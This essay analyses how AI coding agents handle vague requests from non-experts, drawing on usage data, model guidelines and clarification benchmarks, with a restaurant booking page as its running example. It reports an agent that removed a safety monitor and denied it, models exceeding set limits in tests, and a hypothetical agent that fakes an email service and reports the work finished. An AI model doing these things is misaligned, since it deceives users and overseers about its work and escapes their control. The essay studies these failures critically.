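Occupation seemed to matter less than expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time and people in other jobs 29 percent. For at least partial success, the figures were 89 and 88 percent. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven percentage points of software workers, with managers slightly ahead of them. Anthropic concludes that success depends on how well people understand the problem, not on whether they have trained in coding.

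### What the expertise rating measures

Suppose the restaurant owner uses Claude Code twice. In the first session, she types "make me a page where customers can book a table". In the second, she writes that she closes on Mondays, that each party keeps its table for 90 minutes, and that parties of more than eight must book by phone. She knows as much about restaurants in the first session as in the second, but the model would probably rate her as a novice in the first and much higher in the second, because its rating depends only on what she writes.

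The rating therefore partly measures how well users specify what they want. Anthropic's results are good evidence that sessions with precise instructions tend to go better, but weaker evidence that knowing the subject causes the improvement. An owner with twenty years of experience gets no benefit from what she knows if she leaves it out of her request.

The expertise rating also overlaps with the measure of success. What the user asks Claude to verify is one sign of expertise, and passing tests are one sign of verified success, so a user who asks for tests can improve both. Commits are another sign of verified success, but a restaurant owner may not know what a commit is. If she gets a page she likes and closes the window without commenting, the model may classify the session as a success but have no hard evidence to verify it.

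This overlap cannot explain everything, because partial success requires no hard evidence and 23 percent of novice sessions still fell short of it, compared with 8 or 9 percent of sessions at intermediate level or above. But the model that rated expertise also had access to how each session ended. A user who accepts a bad result may look less knowledgeable than one who catches the mistake, even if both began with the same request.

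Anthropic has no record of whether people later used the software or whether it worked for them. A booking page that exposed every customer's phone number could count as a verified success. The company also acknowledges that the model's labels are difficult to check, partly because many sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude, if told to label every conversation, will always give an answer, even when there is little evidence for it. The warning is about written summaries, but a five-point rating of expertise could have the same problem, especially in a session of about four turns.

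Anthropic is studying its own product, and it benefits from the conclusion that people in any occupation can use it nearly as well as programmers. It also published a less flattering finding, that novices give up on troubled sessions about three times as often. Outside researchers could, in principle, check the results. In a pilot described in the same appendix, three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude conversations and were free to publish unwelcome results. One of them, METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, received summary data on about 250,000 Claude Code conversations.

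### Knowing the subject and knowing how to program

Anthropic did not measure coding skill directly. A model guessed the user's occupation in about 70 percent of sessions, using clues such as file names, vocabulary and documents. Occupation is a poor substitute for coding skill, because many scientists and financial analysts can program, and people outside software who choose Claude Code are probably more likely to program than their colleagues.

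A large effect of coding skill could therefore look small when we compare occupations. Suppose people who can code reach verified success 36 percent of the time and people who can't code reach it 20 percent of the time. If 90 percent of the software workers and 55 percent of the others can code, the two groups' success rates are

Software workers: 0.90 × 36 + 0.10 × 20 = 34.4 percent

Other occupations: 0.55 × 36 + 0.45 × 20 = 28.8 percent

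These assumptions are invented, but they produce almost exactly the difference that Anthropic found, even though coders have an advantage of 16 percentage points.

The expertise rating doesn't separate domain knowledge from programming knowledge either. When the task is fixing a complicated program, understanding the program is part of understanding the problem. Anthropic's example of an expert session shows deep knowledge of a codebase and its technical environment. Some of the experts in the study must have been experts in programming, so their success can't show that domain expertise matters more than programming expertise.

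In the Zurich experiment, by contrast, Thorgeirsson and colleagues tested programming knowledge directly and found that it did matter. When they analyzed their computer science test and the writing essay together, the test uniquely explained about twice as much of the variation in app scores as the essay did.

Both findings can be true, partly because the two studies compared different people. The students in Zurich all learned about the same apps by trying them out, so domain expertise could explain little of the difference in their results. Claude Code users ranged from people who knew little about the work to people who had done it for years. The kind of knowledge that varies most among a study's participants will tend to appear most important, provided the study measures it well.

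The size of the gap may also depend on how strictly success is measured. The gap between software workers and other people was one percentage point under Anthropic's looser measure and five under its stricter one. The Zurich researchers were stricter still, grading every core feature of the finished app. Programming knowledge may help more with getting a page to work completely than with getting one that mostly works, where it may help little. Two comparisons are not enough to establish this, particularly as software workers may also be more likely to leave the evidence that Anthropic's stricter measure requires.

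Or both studies may largely reflect the ability to give precise instructions. In the Zurich study, the quality of students' prompts predicted their results better than any of the tests did, and in Anthropic's, precise instructions raise a person's rating. People may become precise by knowing the subject or by knowing how programs work, but the two groups will be precise about different things. The restaurant owner knows that regulars linger on Fridays and that the large table by the door seats nine. A programmer who has never worked in a restaurant is more likely to ask what happens when two customers book the last table in the same second.

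An experiment could test this by asking restaurant managers and people from other jobs to build a booking page. Half of each group would know how to program. The researchers would grade how well each page handles the restaurant's rules separately from technical protections such as preventing double bookings, because a single score could hide the effects of job knowledge and programming knowledge. If the two help in different ways, the managers should do better on the rules, whether or not they can program, and the programmers should do better on the protections.

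## What AI companies tell their models to do with vague requests

The restaurant owner cannot list every decision behind her booking page, so the result depends a lot on what the model does with the ones she leaves open. It can guess without telling her, guess and tell her, or ask. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their models should behave, including in this situation, and both train their models on them.

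### Reading a request too literally or too liberally

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Anthropic mostly explains its reasons instead of setting rules, because it wants Claude to handle unforeseen situations, but it keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes cases. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it last rewrote on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the spec a set of rules for action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the rewrite may have widened this difference.

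The two companies, however, want their models to handle vague requests in much the same way. Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally", to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards, and to respect their right to make the decisions that are theirs.

A model that reads the booking page request too literally might build a form that thanks the customer but stores the booking where no one at the restaurant can find it. A model that reads it too liberally might add a loyalty program and charge customers a deposit. The owner's underlying goal is probably to fill her tables without answering the telephone during dinner. Her unstated standards include that the page works on a phone and doesn't double-book tables.

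OpenAI also wants its models to look past the literal words to what the person is trying to achieve, according to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a comparison of the new Model Spec with the previous version by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in the cases its users did not anticipate, which is where they need it most. It also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it should not act as though she has already made the decision it predicts she will make.

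Suppose the model correctly predicts that the owner will want deposits after a few parties don't show up. Under OpenAI's guidance, it could suggest deposits, but it shouldn't add them to the page based on that prediction.

### When to guess, when to say so and when to ask

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that when something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be expensive, OpenAI's models should disclose their assumption or ask instead of silently deciding. One of OpenAI's examples is an agent that pays invoices automatically but checks with the user when a supplier's bank details have changed. Mowshowitz adds that if a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the likely meanings where it can.

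The model should also keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. If the owner once asked it to block bookings on a Friday for a private party, it should not conclude that she closes every Friday. An explicit instruction from her takes priority over any preference it inferred from earlier conversations.

This still leaves the model to decide what counts as unclear, sensitive or expensive. A rough calculation shows why the answer should differ from one decision to the next. Suppose a question costs the owner one minute, and a line reporting an assumption costs her a quarter of a minute to read. She catches a wrong assumption from the report 80 percent of the time. If p is the chance that the default is wrong, E the cost of fixing it early and L the cost of fixing it late, the expected costs are

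Silent guess: p × L

Reported guess: 0.25 + p × (0.8E + 0.2L)

Question: 1

All the numbers in the table are invented, and the costs are in minutes of the owner's time.

| Decision | Chance the default is wrong | Cost of fixing it early / late | Silent guess | Reported guess | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color of the button | 0.5 | 1 / 1 | **0.50** | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Largest party | 0.1 | 2 / 20 | 2.00 | **0.81** | 1.00 |
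| How long a party keeps its table | 0.3 | 2 / 60 | 18.00 | 4.33 | **1.00** |

The model should choose the button's color without comment. Color is the decision it is most likely to get wrong, but the owner will see the button immediately and can change it with one more prompt. The model should ask how long a booking lasts, because she might otherwise discover the mistake only after several chaotic evenings.

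The calculation assumes that she knows the answer and that every question has the same downside. In practice, the tenth probably has a bigger downside than the first, because by then she may be answering carelessly or have given up.

### Applying the guidance to the booking page

Neither company discusses a restaurant's booking page, but the table below is a reasonable application of what they say to the ten open decisions.

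| Open decision | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Layout, colors and wording | Settle it silently |
| Two customers wanting the last table | Settle it silently, and accept only one |
| Details the customer must give | Settle it silently, and collect only what the restaurant needs |
| Largest party | Choose a limit and report it |
| Instant confirmation or staff approval | Choose one and report it |
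| Cancellations and changes | Choose a method and report it |
| Bookable days and hours | Ask |
| How long a party keeps its table | Ask |
| Who can see the list of bookings | Keep it private, and ask who works there |
| How staff learn of a booking | Ask |

The four questions fit into one message: "When are you open, how long does a party usually stay, who on your staff should see the bookings, and how should they hear about new ones?" The owner can answer all of them without knowing anything about software.

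The model should prevent double bookings without asking, because no sensible owner would want the page to accept both customers, and the question would only make her wonder what she had missed. Similarly, it should keep the booking list private, but it needs to know who should still be able to read it. OpenAI's rules on side effects support a private default. According to 日本時事新聞, the model needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. Publishing customers' telephone numbers would arguably be such a side effect, and "make me a page where customers can book a table" doesn't give permission for it.

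OpenAI used to let no one override this rule, but in October it changed the rule so that users can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but it probably makes little difference to our owner, who would never explicitly ask for a public list of her customers.

Other entries in the table are easier to dispute. If the restaurant seats everyone at one long table, the model might need to ask about the largest party. If the model already had the owner's website, it could get her opening hours from there instead of asking. Someone could also defend building the page first and putting all ten decisions in a report, because people often find it easier to correct a page than to imagine one. Both companies leave these choices to the model's judgment.

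Examples could narrow that judgment, but Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new ones have such obvious answers that they help little with difficult cases. The invoice example seems to me to be one of these. Changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud, so almost anyone would check them, and the example doesn't help a model decide whether to ask about a two-hour booking.

The company that runs an app builder can also influence how the model handles vague requests. OpenAI lets developers direct their own applications within the limits it sets, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. In the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, stating assumptions and asking questions was only a guideline, according to *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*. Guidelines are the weakest kind of rule, and context alone can override them. A company that wants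 to impress new customers with a finished page in a minute could presumably tell the model to ask fewer questions.

### Longer and more autonomous work

An agent that works for an hour without supervision makes more decisions between messages and builds later work on earlier guesses, so a wrong guess takes more work to undo. But stopping to ask can also waste more time, because the user may be away when the question arrives and the agent could sit idle for hours.

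Askell and colleagues want Claude to look for ways to avoid the delay of waiting for a person's answer on long tasks. It can ask a question and continue with other work in the meantime, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. They want it to take special care before potentially destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI similarly expected agents to fill in the details of an underspecified request themselves while keeping side effects under control.

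For the booking page, the agent could write the two-hour limit as a single setting, note it in its report and continue. It should stop before it publishes the page or messages real customers. If it tests the confirmation system on last month's bookings, it may text thirty people about past dinners, and it can't unsend those texts.

Misreading a short instruction can do more damage when the agent has access to real files. An earlier version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes everything on it. The user presumably wanted a tidier desktop, and moving the files into a folder called "Old files" would have been a much safer guess.

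### The case for filling gaps and the case for restraint

The best argument for generous interpretation is that non-experts cannot ask for things they don't know exist, such as protection against double bookings, so a model that waits for them to ask will never add it. Asking them to choose between methods of preventing double bookings doesn't solve this, because they lack the knowledge to choose well. People hire professionals partly to avoid such questions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* makes a related point, that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't address.

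Building only what she literally asked for would also waste her time. If she gets a form with no way for staff to read the bookings, she will have to come back and ask for one, and she may reasonably wonder what else she has to spell out.

The argument for restraint is that the model guesses from what restaurants generally need, and the owner's may differ. A deposit may make sense for most restaurants but insult regulars who have eaten at hers for twenty years. If the model adds one unasked, she may assume that booking pages come with deposits, and the model has then set a policy she never considered. Each addition also gives her another thing to check. If a page built exactly as she asked lacks something she needs, she will often notice as soon as she looks for it, but an unwanted rule can apply to customers for months before one complains.

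The case for generosity is stronger for technical protections, such as those missing from the Lovable apps, than for business policies. Owners differ on policies and can usually answer a plain question about them, which favors restraint.

### Whether models follow the guidance

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how closely models follow it. The tests came out in March, seven months before OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec. They cover the whole document, from sensitive topics to tone, so an overall score would be a poor measure of how models handle vague requests for software.

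OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes another test, closer to agents' work, that gives models a difficult or impossible task and records whether they go beyond the limits set for them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so in 48 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is good evidence that the newer model is better at respecting explicit limits. But a one-sentence request for a booking page contains no explicit limits, so a model with a perfect score on this test could still add a deposit that the user didn't ask for.

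In the SWE-chat session logs, Claude Code asked a clarifying question in about 3 percent of turns. To know whether that was too few, someone would have to judge which of the other turns called for one.

An incident that OpenAI disclosed in October is closer to the owner's problem because it concerns what an agent told people about its own work. According to Constantin, one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A single incident doesn't show how often agents misreport their work, and removing a monitor is much more serious than failing to mention an assumption about table times.

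Askell and colleagues expect Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do, as a conscientious professional would be. This is easier when an agent runs into a definite problem, such as a missing file. When it fills a gap in the request with a plausible default, nothing fails, so it may have less reason to mention the choice.

### Why an unreported assumption is hard to correct

Suppose the owner asks for staff to receive an email about each booking, but the agent finds that it has no email account to send from. It writes the code anyway, sets up a stand-in that accepts messages and discards them, and reports that the page is finished. Customers see a confirmation that the restaurant has received their booking, but the staff never get the email and aren't expecting them when they arrive.

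A developer might have noticed the missing account while reading the code. The owner sees only an angry party of six. She may think the customers made a mistake, the email went to spam, or a waiter deleted it. If she tells the agent that "the emails don't work", it may rewrite the message or change the address, because she hasn't told it that there was never an email account. She could have supplied one in a few minutes if the agent had said, "I need an email account before your staff can receive bookings."

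The same applies to assumptions that cause no error. She has to know that the page has a two-hour limit before she can correct it. Otherwise she will see only that the page turns customers away on evenings when the dining room is half empty, and she may conclude that business is slow.

A report helps only if she can understand it. In the calculation above, she caught 80 percent of the wrong assumptions that the model reported. If the report is too technical for her to catch any, reporting the length of a booking costs

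0.25 + 0.3 × 60 = 18.25 minutes

which is slightly worse than the 18 minutes for saying nothing, because she has also spent time reading it. "Public read access is enabled on the bookings table" is an accurate report, and she will probably take it to mean that customers can see which tables are free. "Anyone with the link can read your customers' names and telephone numbers" would get an immediate reply.

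## Whether asking questions first improves the result

A coding agent could avoid some wrong guesses by asking the restaurant owner a few questions before it builds her booking page. Researchers usually test this by deleting information from a complete request. For example, they might remove the sentence about closing on Mondays from a full description of the page and have an agent build from the rest. In another run, the agent can also question a simulated user, normally a second language model that has the full description. The researchers compare both results with what the agent builds from the complete request. If it succeeds 80 percent of the time with the complete request, 40 percent with the shortened one and 60 percent when it can ask questions, then asking recovered half of the drop.

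Missing details can make a coding assistant fail far more often. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) gave GPT-4o small programming exercises after removing part of each description or making it vague. It solved 9 percent of them, compared with 89 percent when it had the missing information. GPT-4o is an old model, and the tests were strict. If an exercise no longer says that a list should run from largest to smallest, a program that sorts it the other way fails, although some users would have been happy with it. The comparison also doesn't show whether GPT-4o could have obtained the missing information by asking.

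### Missing goals, context and constraints

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of missing information do the most damage. It uses 48 office and computer tasks, such as transcribing audio, scheduling a meeting and setting permissions on a folder, with six incomplete versions of each. Each version is unclear about the goal (what the agent should produce), the context (which files or sources it should use) or the constraints (what it must not do). For each of these three, one version is ambiguous, so the request can be read in several ways, and another leaves out something essential.

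One task was to count the lines in a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the agent had to "pick a suitable summary" of the file. In the version with a missing goal, the request included the file's name but no instruction. For the booking page, the goal is to let customers reserve tables, the context includes the spreadsheet that lists the tables, and one constraint might be that the agent must not text existing customers.

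Five models attempted every version in four harnesses. A harness, such as Codex, is the program that gives a model tools and manages the conversation. A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the task and broke none of the original constraints, including any that the shortened request omitted.

| Information in the request | Finished the task | Finished without breaking a constraint | Asked a question | Estimated gain from answers, in points |
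|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | | |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 24.1 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 6.6 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 9.6 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 3.1 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2 |

Agents without a clear goal mostly failed to finish. Agents without the constraints finished as often as those given the complete request, but broke a constraint every time. Their score of zero is a little unfair. In the meeting task, for instance, the complete request prohibited opening certain protected files, but the version without constraints told the agent to use any validation material that seemed useful, so a careful human assistant might have opened the files too.

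The pattern is still plausible for the booking page. An agent that doesn't know what to build has an obvious reason to ask, but one that hasn't been told not to text customers can finish the page, test the text messages on real phone numbers, and report that everything works.

### How Huang and colleagues estimated the gains

The estimated gain from asking was about 15 percentage points for goals, 8 for context and 3 for constraints, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions. These are estimates because nobody answered the agents' questions. When an agent asked something, Huang and colleagues replaced that run's result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. Runs without a question kept their original results.

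The gain therefore depends on how often agents asked and on how much better they did with complete information. When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8 percent of runs, and replacing the results of those runs raised their success rate by about 75.5 points:

0.318 × 75.5 ≈ 24 points

When the constraints were missing, the replacement would have raised success by 64.8 points, which is nearly as much, but agents asked in only 4.9 percent of runs:

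0.049 × 64.8 ≈ 3.2 points

The gain for constraints was small at least partly because agents asked about missing constraints less often than about missing goals, so answers about constraints may still be useful. If agents had asked about both equally often, and the answers had been equally helpful, the gain would have been about 21 points. Huang and colleagues advise users with little time to write to state constraints first, because agents are unlikely to ask about them.

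The method favors asking questions in two ways. It treats a single question as restoring everything missing from the request, though a real user might answer it and leave other gaps open. It also doesn't count what the agent did before asking, so an agent that had already opened a protected file could still get credit for a clean run.

How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the harness. When requests were incomplete, agents asked in 26.6 percent of runs in NullClaw, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three harnesses. DeepSeek's larger model asked in 47.3 percent of runs in NullClaw, with an estimated gain of 27.2 points, but in only 3.0 percent in OpenClaw, with an estimated gain of 0.4 points. GPT-5.6-Sol asked more often in OpenClaw than in NullClaw. The other three harnesses differed little from one another, so NullClaw accounts for most of this result. Still,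 the same model can ask often in one product and rarely in another.

### Training a model to ask fewer questions

Agents that ask questions more often could still ask the wrong ones. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions that matter and that the user can answer. Given a report of a problem in open-source software, CLARITI asks all its questions at the start. A simulated user with the complete report answers them, and a separate coding agent then tries to fix the problem.

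The researchers deleted different kinds of information from real reports to measure how each affected the agent's success rate. Across 700 shortened reports, the rate dropped from 43.8 to 23.7 percent. Descriptions of the error, such as the exact message, seemed to help the most, but the estimates were too uncertain to rank the kinds of information firmly.

A question counted as answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or copy, or for the result of a simple action. A typical answerable question was "Which Python version?", while a typical unanswerable one was "What is the middleware execution order?"

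CLARITI first learned from 3,000 examples of shortened reports with suitable questions. It then practiced on another 1,000 reports, where a second model scored its questions on four things:

- how many asked for something the report did not already contain
- how many were specific to this report rather than generic or repetitive
- how many the complete report could answer
- how important the requested kind of information was

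The reward was the average of the four scores. The questions were scored in stages, and a set that scored too low at any stage received nothing. Without this cutoff, the model could have earned points for answerability by asking about facts already in the report.

The table shows the results on 250 shortened reports.

| Who asked the questions | Questions per report | Problems fixed |
|---|---|---|
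| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the complete report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 amounts to three reports out of 250, so they effectively tied, but CLARITI needed 41 percent fewer questions. It recovered

(36.8 − 22.4) / (41.6 − 22.4) = 75 percent

of what the agent had lost. Even so, only about 37 percent of its questions were answerable, or roughly one per report. GPT-5 had a similar percentage and so got nearly two answers per report, without any benefit from the second.

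In a separate comparison of questions from GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, success levelled off as the number of questions rose, and a smaller share of them could be answered. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that bad questions cancel the benefit of good ones by giving the agent irrelevant material to read. But the models seem to have chosen how many questions to ask, so the longer lists may have come from harder reports.

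When the researchers removed answerability from the reward, the success rate fell to 24.4 percent, barely better than asking nothing. They take this as confirmation that unanswerable questions do harm. I find this hard to reconcile with their measurements, which show that the share of answerable questions fell only from 37 to 34 percent. Something else about the questions must have changed.

CLARITI's priorities may also suit repairs better than new software. Its training gave error descriptions more than three times the weight of expected behavior (what the program should do). Before her page exists, the restaurant owner has no error to describe and can talk about nearly nothing except what the page should do. CLARITI's style of question is easier to reuse. For a report about stray spaces in a printed document, its question called for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, which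 anyone can send. GPT-5's question was whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program's internal spacing.

The number of rounds of questions also depends on how an agent groups them. ClarEval instructed eleven coding agents to ask questions before writing code, and a script supplied the answers. GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions into one message, so it needed an average of only 1.5 rounds to obtain 95 percent of the missing details. Qwen2.5-Coder would ask about one detail and identify the next only after receiving an answer. It obtained 64 percent of the details in an average of 2.4 rounds.

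### Questions about what the user has already said

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) checked whether agents' questions covered what users had left out. The agents operated a web browser and wrote no code. Their 74 tasks included ordering food, booking somewhere to stay and comparing information from several websites. A language model played 44 people, including retirees, students and specialists, who knew the full task but asked for it in their own words. Nine models attempted the tasks and could ask up to five questions per attempt. Their average score fell from 0.69 with the original instructions to 0.44 with the personal requests.

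Most of the omissions were in tasks that involved finding information. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23 percent of its runs on those tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12 percent. No other model did so in more than 5 percent. Across all tasks, the nine models asked 609 questions. Of these, 24 percent were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53 percent were about one the user had already stated, and 23 percent were not about a requirement. These three percentages are approximate because a model labeled what each user had stated, and two human annotators agreed with its labels only modestly after correcting for chance.

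A question about a stated requirement can still be useful. When users wanted to review something before the agent sent it, agents asked in 78 percent of runs, mostly to confirm. The owner would want the agent to check with her before it texts her customers, but that kind of question will not reveal requirements she forgot to mention.

Li, Cao and colleagues then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Its average score on the personal requests went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could be due to chance. Its successes on the original instructions for tasks such as booking and ordering dropped from 21 of 36 to 17. Those instructions were already complete, but the simulated user answered the unnecessary questions with new constraints, such as a year for which the website had no data, and the agent failed because it followed them.

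Questions could have prevented only some of the failures. Among the runs that scored lower with a personal request than with the original, 17 percent lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned. The figure was 23 percent for the simulated retirees and 6 percent for the specialists. In 60 percent of the same runs, the agent tried to do what the user asked but got some of it wrong. Similarly, developers in the coding sessions objected most often because the agent had not followed a clear instruction.

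### When a question is worth the owner's time

The earlier comparison of silent guesses, reports and questions reduces to a simple rule if the model can only guess or ask. With p as the chance of a wrong guess, R as the time the owner would spend getting it put right, and c as the time she needs to answer, the model should ask when

p × R > c

If a model's guess has a 30 percent chance of being wrong and a wrong guess wastes 20 minutes of the user's time, guessing wastes 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes on average. Answering a question takes the user one minute, so the model should ask. With these times, a question is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 5 percent.

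This again assumes that she knows the answer. Now suppose the model's question is "Should I cache table availability?" and she has no idea what it means. Caching here means that the page keeps a copy of the list of free tables for a short time instead of checking the bookings at every visit. The table uses the same invented numbers as before.

| What happens | Chance the choice is wrong | Expected cost in minutes |
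|---|---|---|
| The model guesses without asking | 0.3 | 6 |
| She knows the answer | 0 | 1 |
| She replies "you decide" | 0.3 | 7 |
| She picks yes or no at random | 0.5 | 11 |

Asking her is worse than guessing if she can't answer, and much worse if she answers anyway. The rule needs another term, q, for the chance that the choice is still wrong after she has replied:

(p − q) × R > c

Here the question is worthwhile only if q is below 0.25, meaning her reply leads to the right choice more than three quarters of the time.

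The model can improve those odds by asking about something she knows. It could put the same question in terms of her restaurant: "Is it all right if the calendar takes a minute to show that a table has been booked?" She may remember last Valentine's Day and say no.

It can also make it easy for her to admit that she doesn't know. Imagine that she can answer 37 percent of the model's questions, the share that CLARITI's simulated user could answer. If she says "you decide" to the rest, the expected cost of a question is

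1 + 0.63 × 0.3 × 20 ≈ 4.8 minutes

which is still better than the 6 minutes for guessing. If she picks at random instead, it is

1 + 0.63 × 0.5 × 20 = 7.3 minutes

and the model should have kept quiet. A form that makes her choose between two technical options, without a third button for "choose for me", could therefore turn a useful set of questions into a harmful one.

### What simulated users know that real ones may not

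Most of these experiments used a complete task with a detail removed, so a correct answer always existed. The simulated user in the CLARITI experiment had the full report, ClarEval's script contained the answers, and Huang and colleagues assumed that any answer would be complete. This is realistic for users who left out something they know, but much less so for users who haven't formed a preference or can't describe it. Those users may do better if they are shown alternatives than if they are asked a question.

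The estimated gains are probably too high for such users. If real people could answer only half of the agents' questions about goals, and the other questions changed nothing, the 15-point gain would shrink to about 7 or 8 points.

People also seem to discover missing requirements by looking at a result. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI system that searches the literature and writes reports. They found 203 cases where someone rephrased a request after reading an answer. In 176 of these, the last version included information missing from the first, often a time period or population, a precise technical term, or a preference about the answer. The junior researchers may have known some of this from the start, but they could have learned a technical term from the answer itself, in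 which case asking them questions beforehand would not have produced it.

UserSWE, which Wu and colleagues built from records of real coding sessions, simulates developers more realistically. The simulated developers may begin with a vague complaint and then blame the wrong part of the program. They also respond to the agent's work, usually by raising the most serious failure they can observe. The best agent after one turn had fixed 32 percent of the 72 tasks, while the best after eight turns had fixed 82 percent, so much of the benefit of a conversation may come after the first attempt. But these developers answer direct questions directly, which may be the hardest part for a non-expert.

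Simulated users can also make questions look less useful than they are. Li, Cao and colleagues found that 78 percent of their simulated users' answers added details that were not in the task, but they scored the agents against the original task. When a real owner replies that she also wants customers to mention allergies, she is giving the agent an actual requirement, and a page without it would be worse. The scoring may therefore explain part of the damage from forced questions.

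Li, Cao and colleagues also cite a study by Zhou and colleagues that replaced the simulated customers in an existing test with 451 people. The simulated customers were wordier, more polite and more complete in their opening requests than the people were. If real people say less at the start, agents have more to gain by asking them questions, even if their answers are worse.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) describes a more direct check on the simulation. Participants read replays in which a simulated version of themselves continued one of their own recorded sessions with a coding agent, then rated whether it asked for things and reacted to the agent as they would have. The analysis covers 16 people, all of whom had used coding agents before, so it can't show whether a simulation would resemble a restaurant owner using one for the first time.

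### Questions and plans in coding products

Some products already let the agent ask questions. Claude Code has a tool for this and can propose a plan before it changes any code. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) notes that Claude Code asks only sporadically, which fits the session logs. Other products may ask more or fewer questions than the experiments suggest. For example, Huang and colleagues ran Codex in a non-interactive mode, so people using it normally may get more questions.

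A plan lets the owner object to the decisions it states, such as a maximum party size of eight. If it doesn't mention who can see the list of bookings, she has to notice the omission herself. A question would draw her attention to that decision, but the agent can ask it only if it has recognized that the decision needs to be made.

In the same paper's user trial, fourteen participants completed one programming task with Claude Code and another with Aporia, a research tool built around explicit design decisions. The researchers studied how well developers understood what the agent had built, which matters at least as much to someone who can't read the code. But the participants were all developers, and they did not work on their own projects.

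One task was to restrict access to research papers in an existing app. Participants read in the instructions that any logged-in user could currently view every paper and all its data. A restaurant owner gets no such warning, so when an agent asks her, "Who on your staff should be able to see the bookings?", she may be learning for the first time that other people could see them.

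## Writing a specification before the code

The restaurant owner could write down her rules first instead of waiting for an agent to ask the right questions. She would then give the agent a specification, meaning any explicit statement of what the program must do or look like. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes what happened when a professor of primary-school studies in Bucharest did this.

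### A teacher's specification for school trips

The teacher, one of the paper's two authors, works with children aged 6 to 11 and has no background in software development. She is skilled at using apps made with Microsoft Access, a database program, and had recently completed an online course on Google's AI tools. She wanted an app to manage school trips and wrote a specification for it in Romanian, which is about 800 words long in English translation.

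Much of the document consists of rules that any teacher could state. A class has between 10 and 27 students. Students must be at least six when they enroll and can belong to only one class in a year. Only students in the class making a trip can register for it. The document also lists the menus, forms and reports she wanted, down to a dark navy background for the menu.

Her co-author, a database specialist, added four technical clauses to the specification to shorten it and reduce the risk of serious bugs, so it is not purely a non-expert's work. One clause required "referential integrity", which stops the app from keeping, for example, a trip registration for a student who isn't in the database.

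Google AI Studio built the app in about seven minutes, and testing it then took more than 24 hours. The co-author built his own version in Access from the same document in about four hours.

### Which faults came from the document

The app got most of the rules right. It rejected duplicate students, schools and classes, and when the teacher added children to a class, it offered only those who were old enough and had no class that year. The report on tourist attractions was deliberately left vague, and the model filled the gap well by counting the trips and children for each attraction.

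The table sorts the main faults by what the document contained.

| Fault | What the document contained | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The user gets a web app that only imitates Access | A request for an Access application | The model did not follow it |
| The list of unpaid fees includes students who have paid | A request for students who had not paid by the day before | The model did not follow it |
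| Typing a birth date, instead of picking it from the calendar, gets around the age limits | The age limits | The model applied the rule in only one place |
| Headings in the trip totals are one column out of place | A request for the totals | Bug |
| A student's age stays the same after a change of birth date | Nothing, since the model added the age column itself | Bug |
| A class can make the same trip twice on one day | Nothing, on purpose | Unstated requirement |
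| A class of 2025 can take a trip in 2030, or in the year 1 | Nothing | Unstated requirement |
| Most lists appear in no particular order | Nothing | Unstated requirement |

The unsorted lists are partly the model's fault too. Access lets people sort lists and resize columns, so someone who asks for an Access application has little reason to request either. The model's imitation lacked features that she could reasonably have taken for granted.

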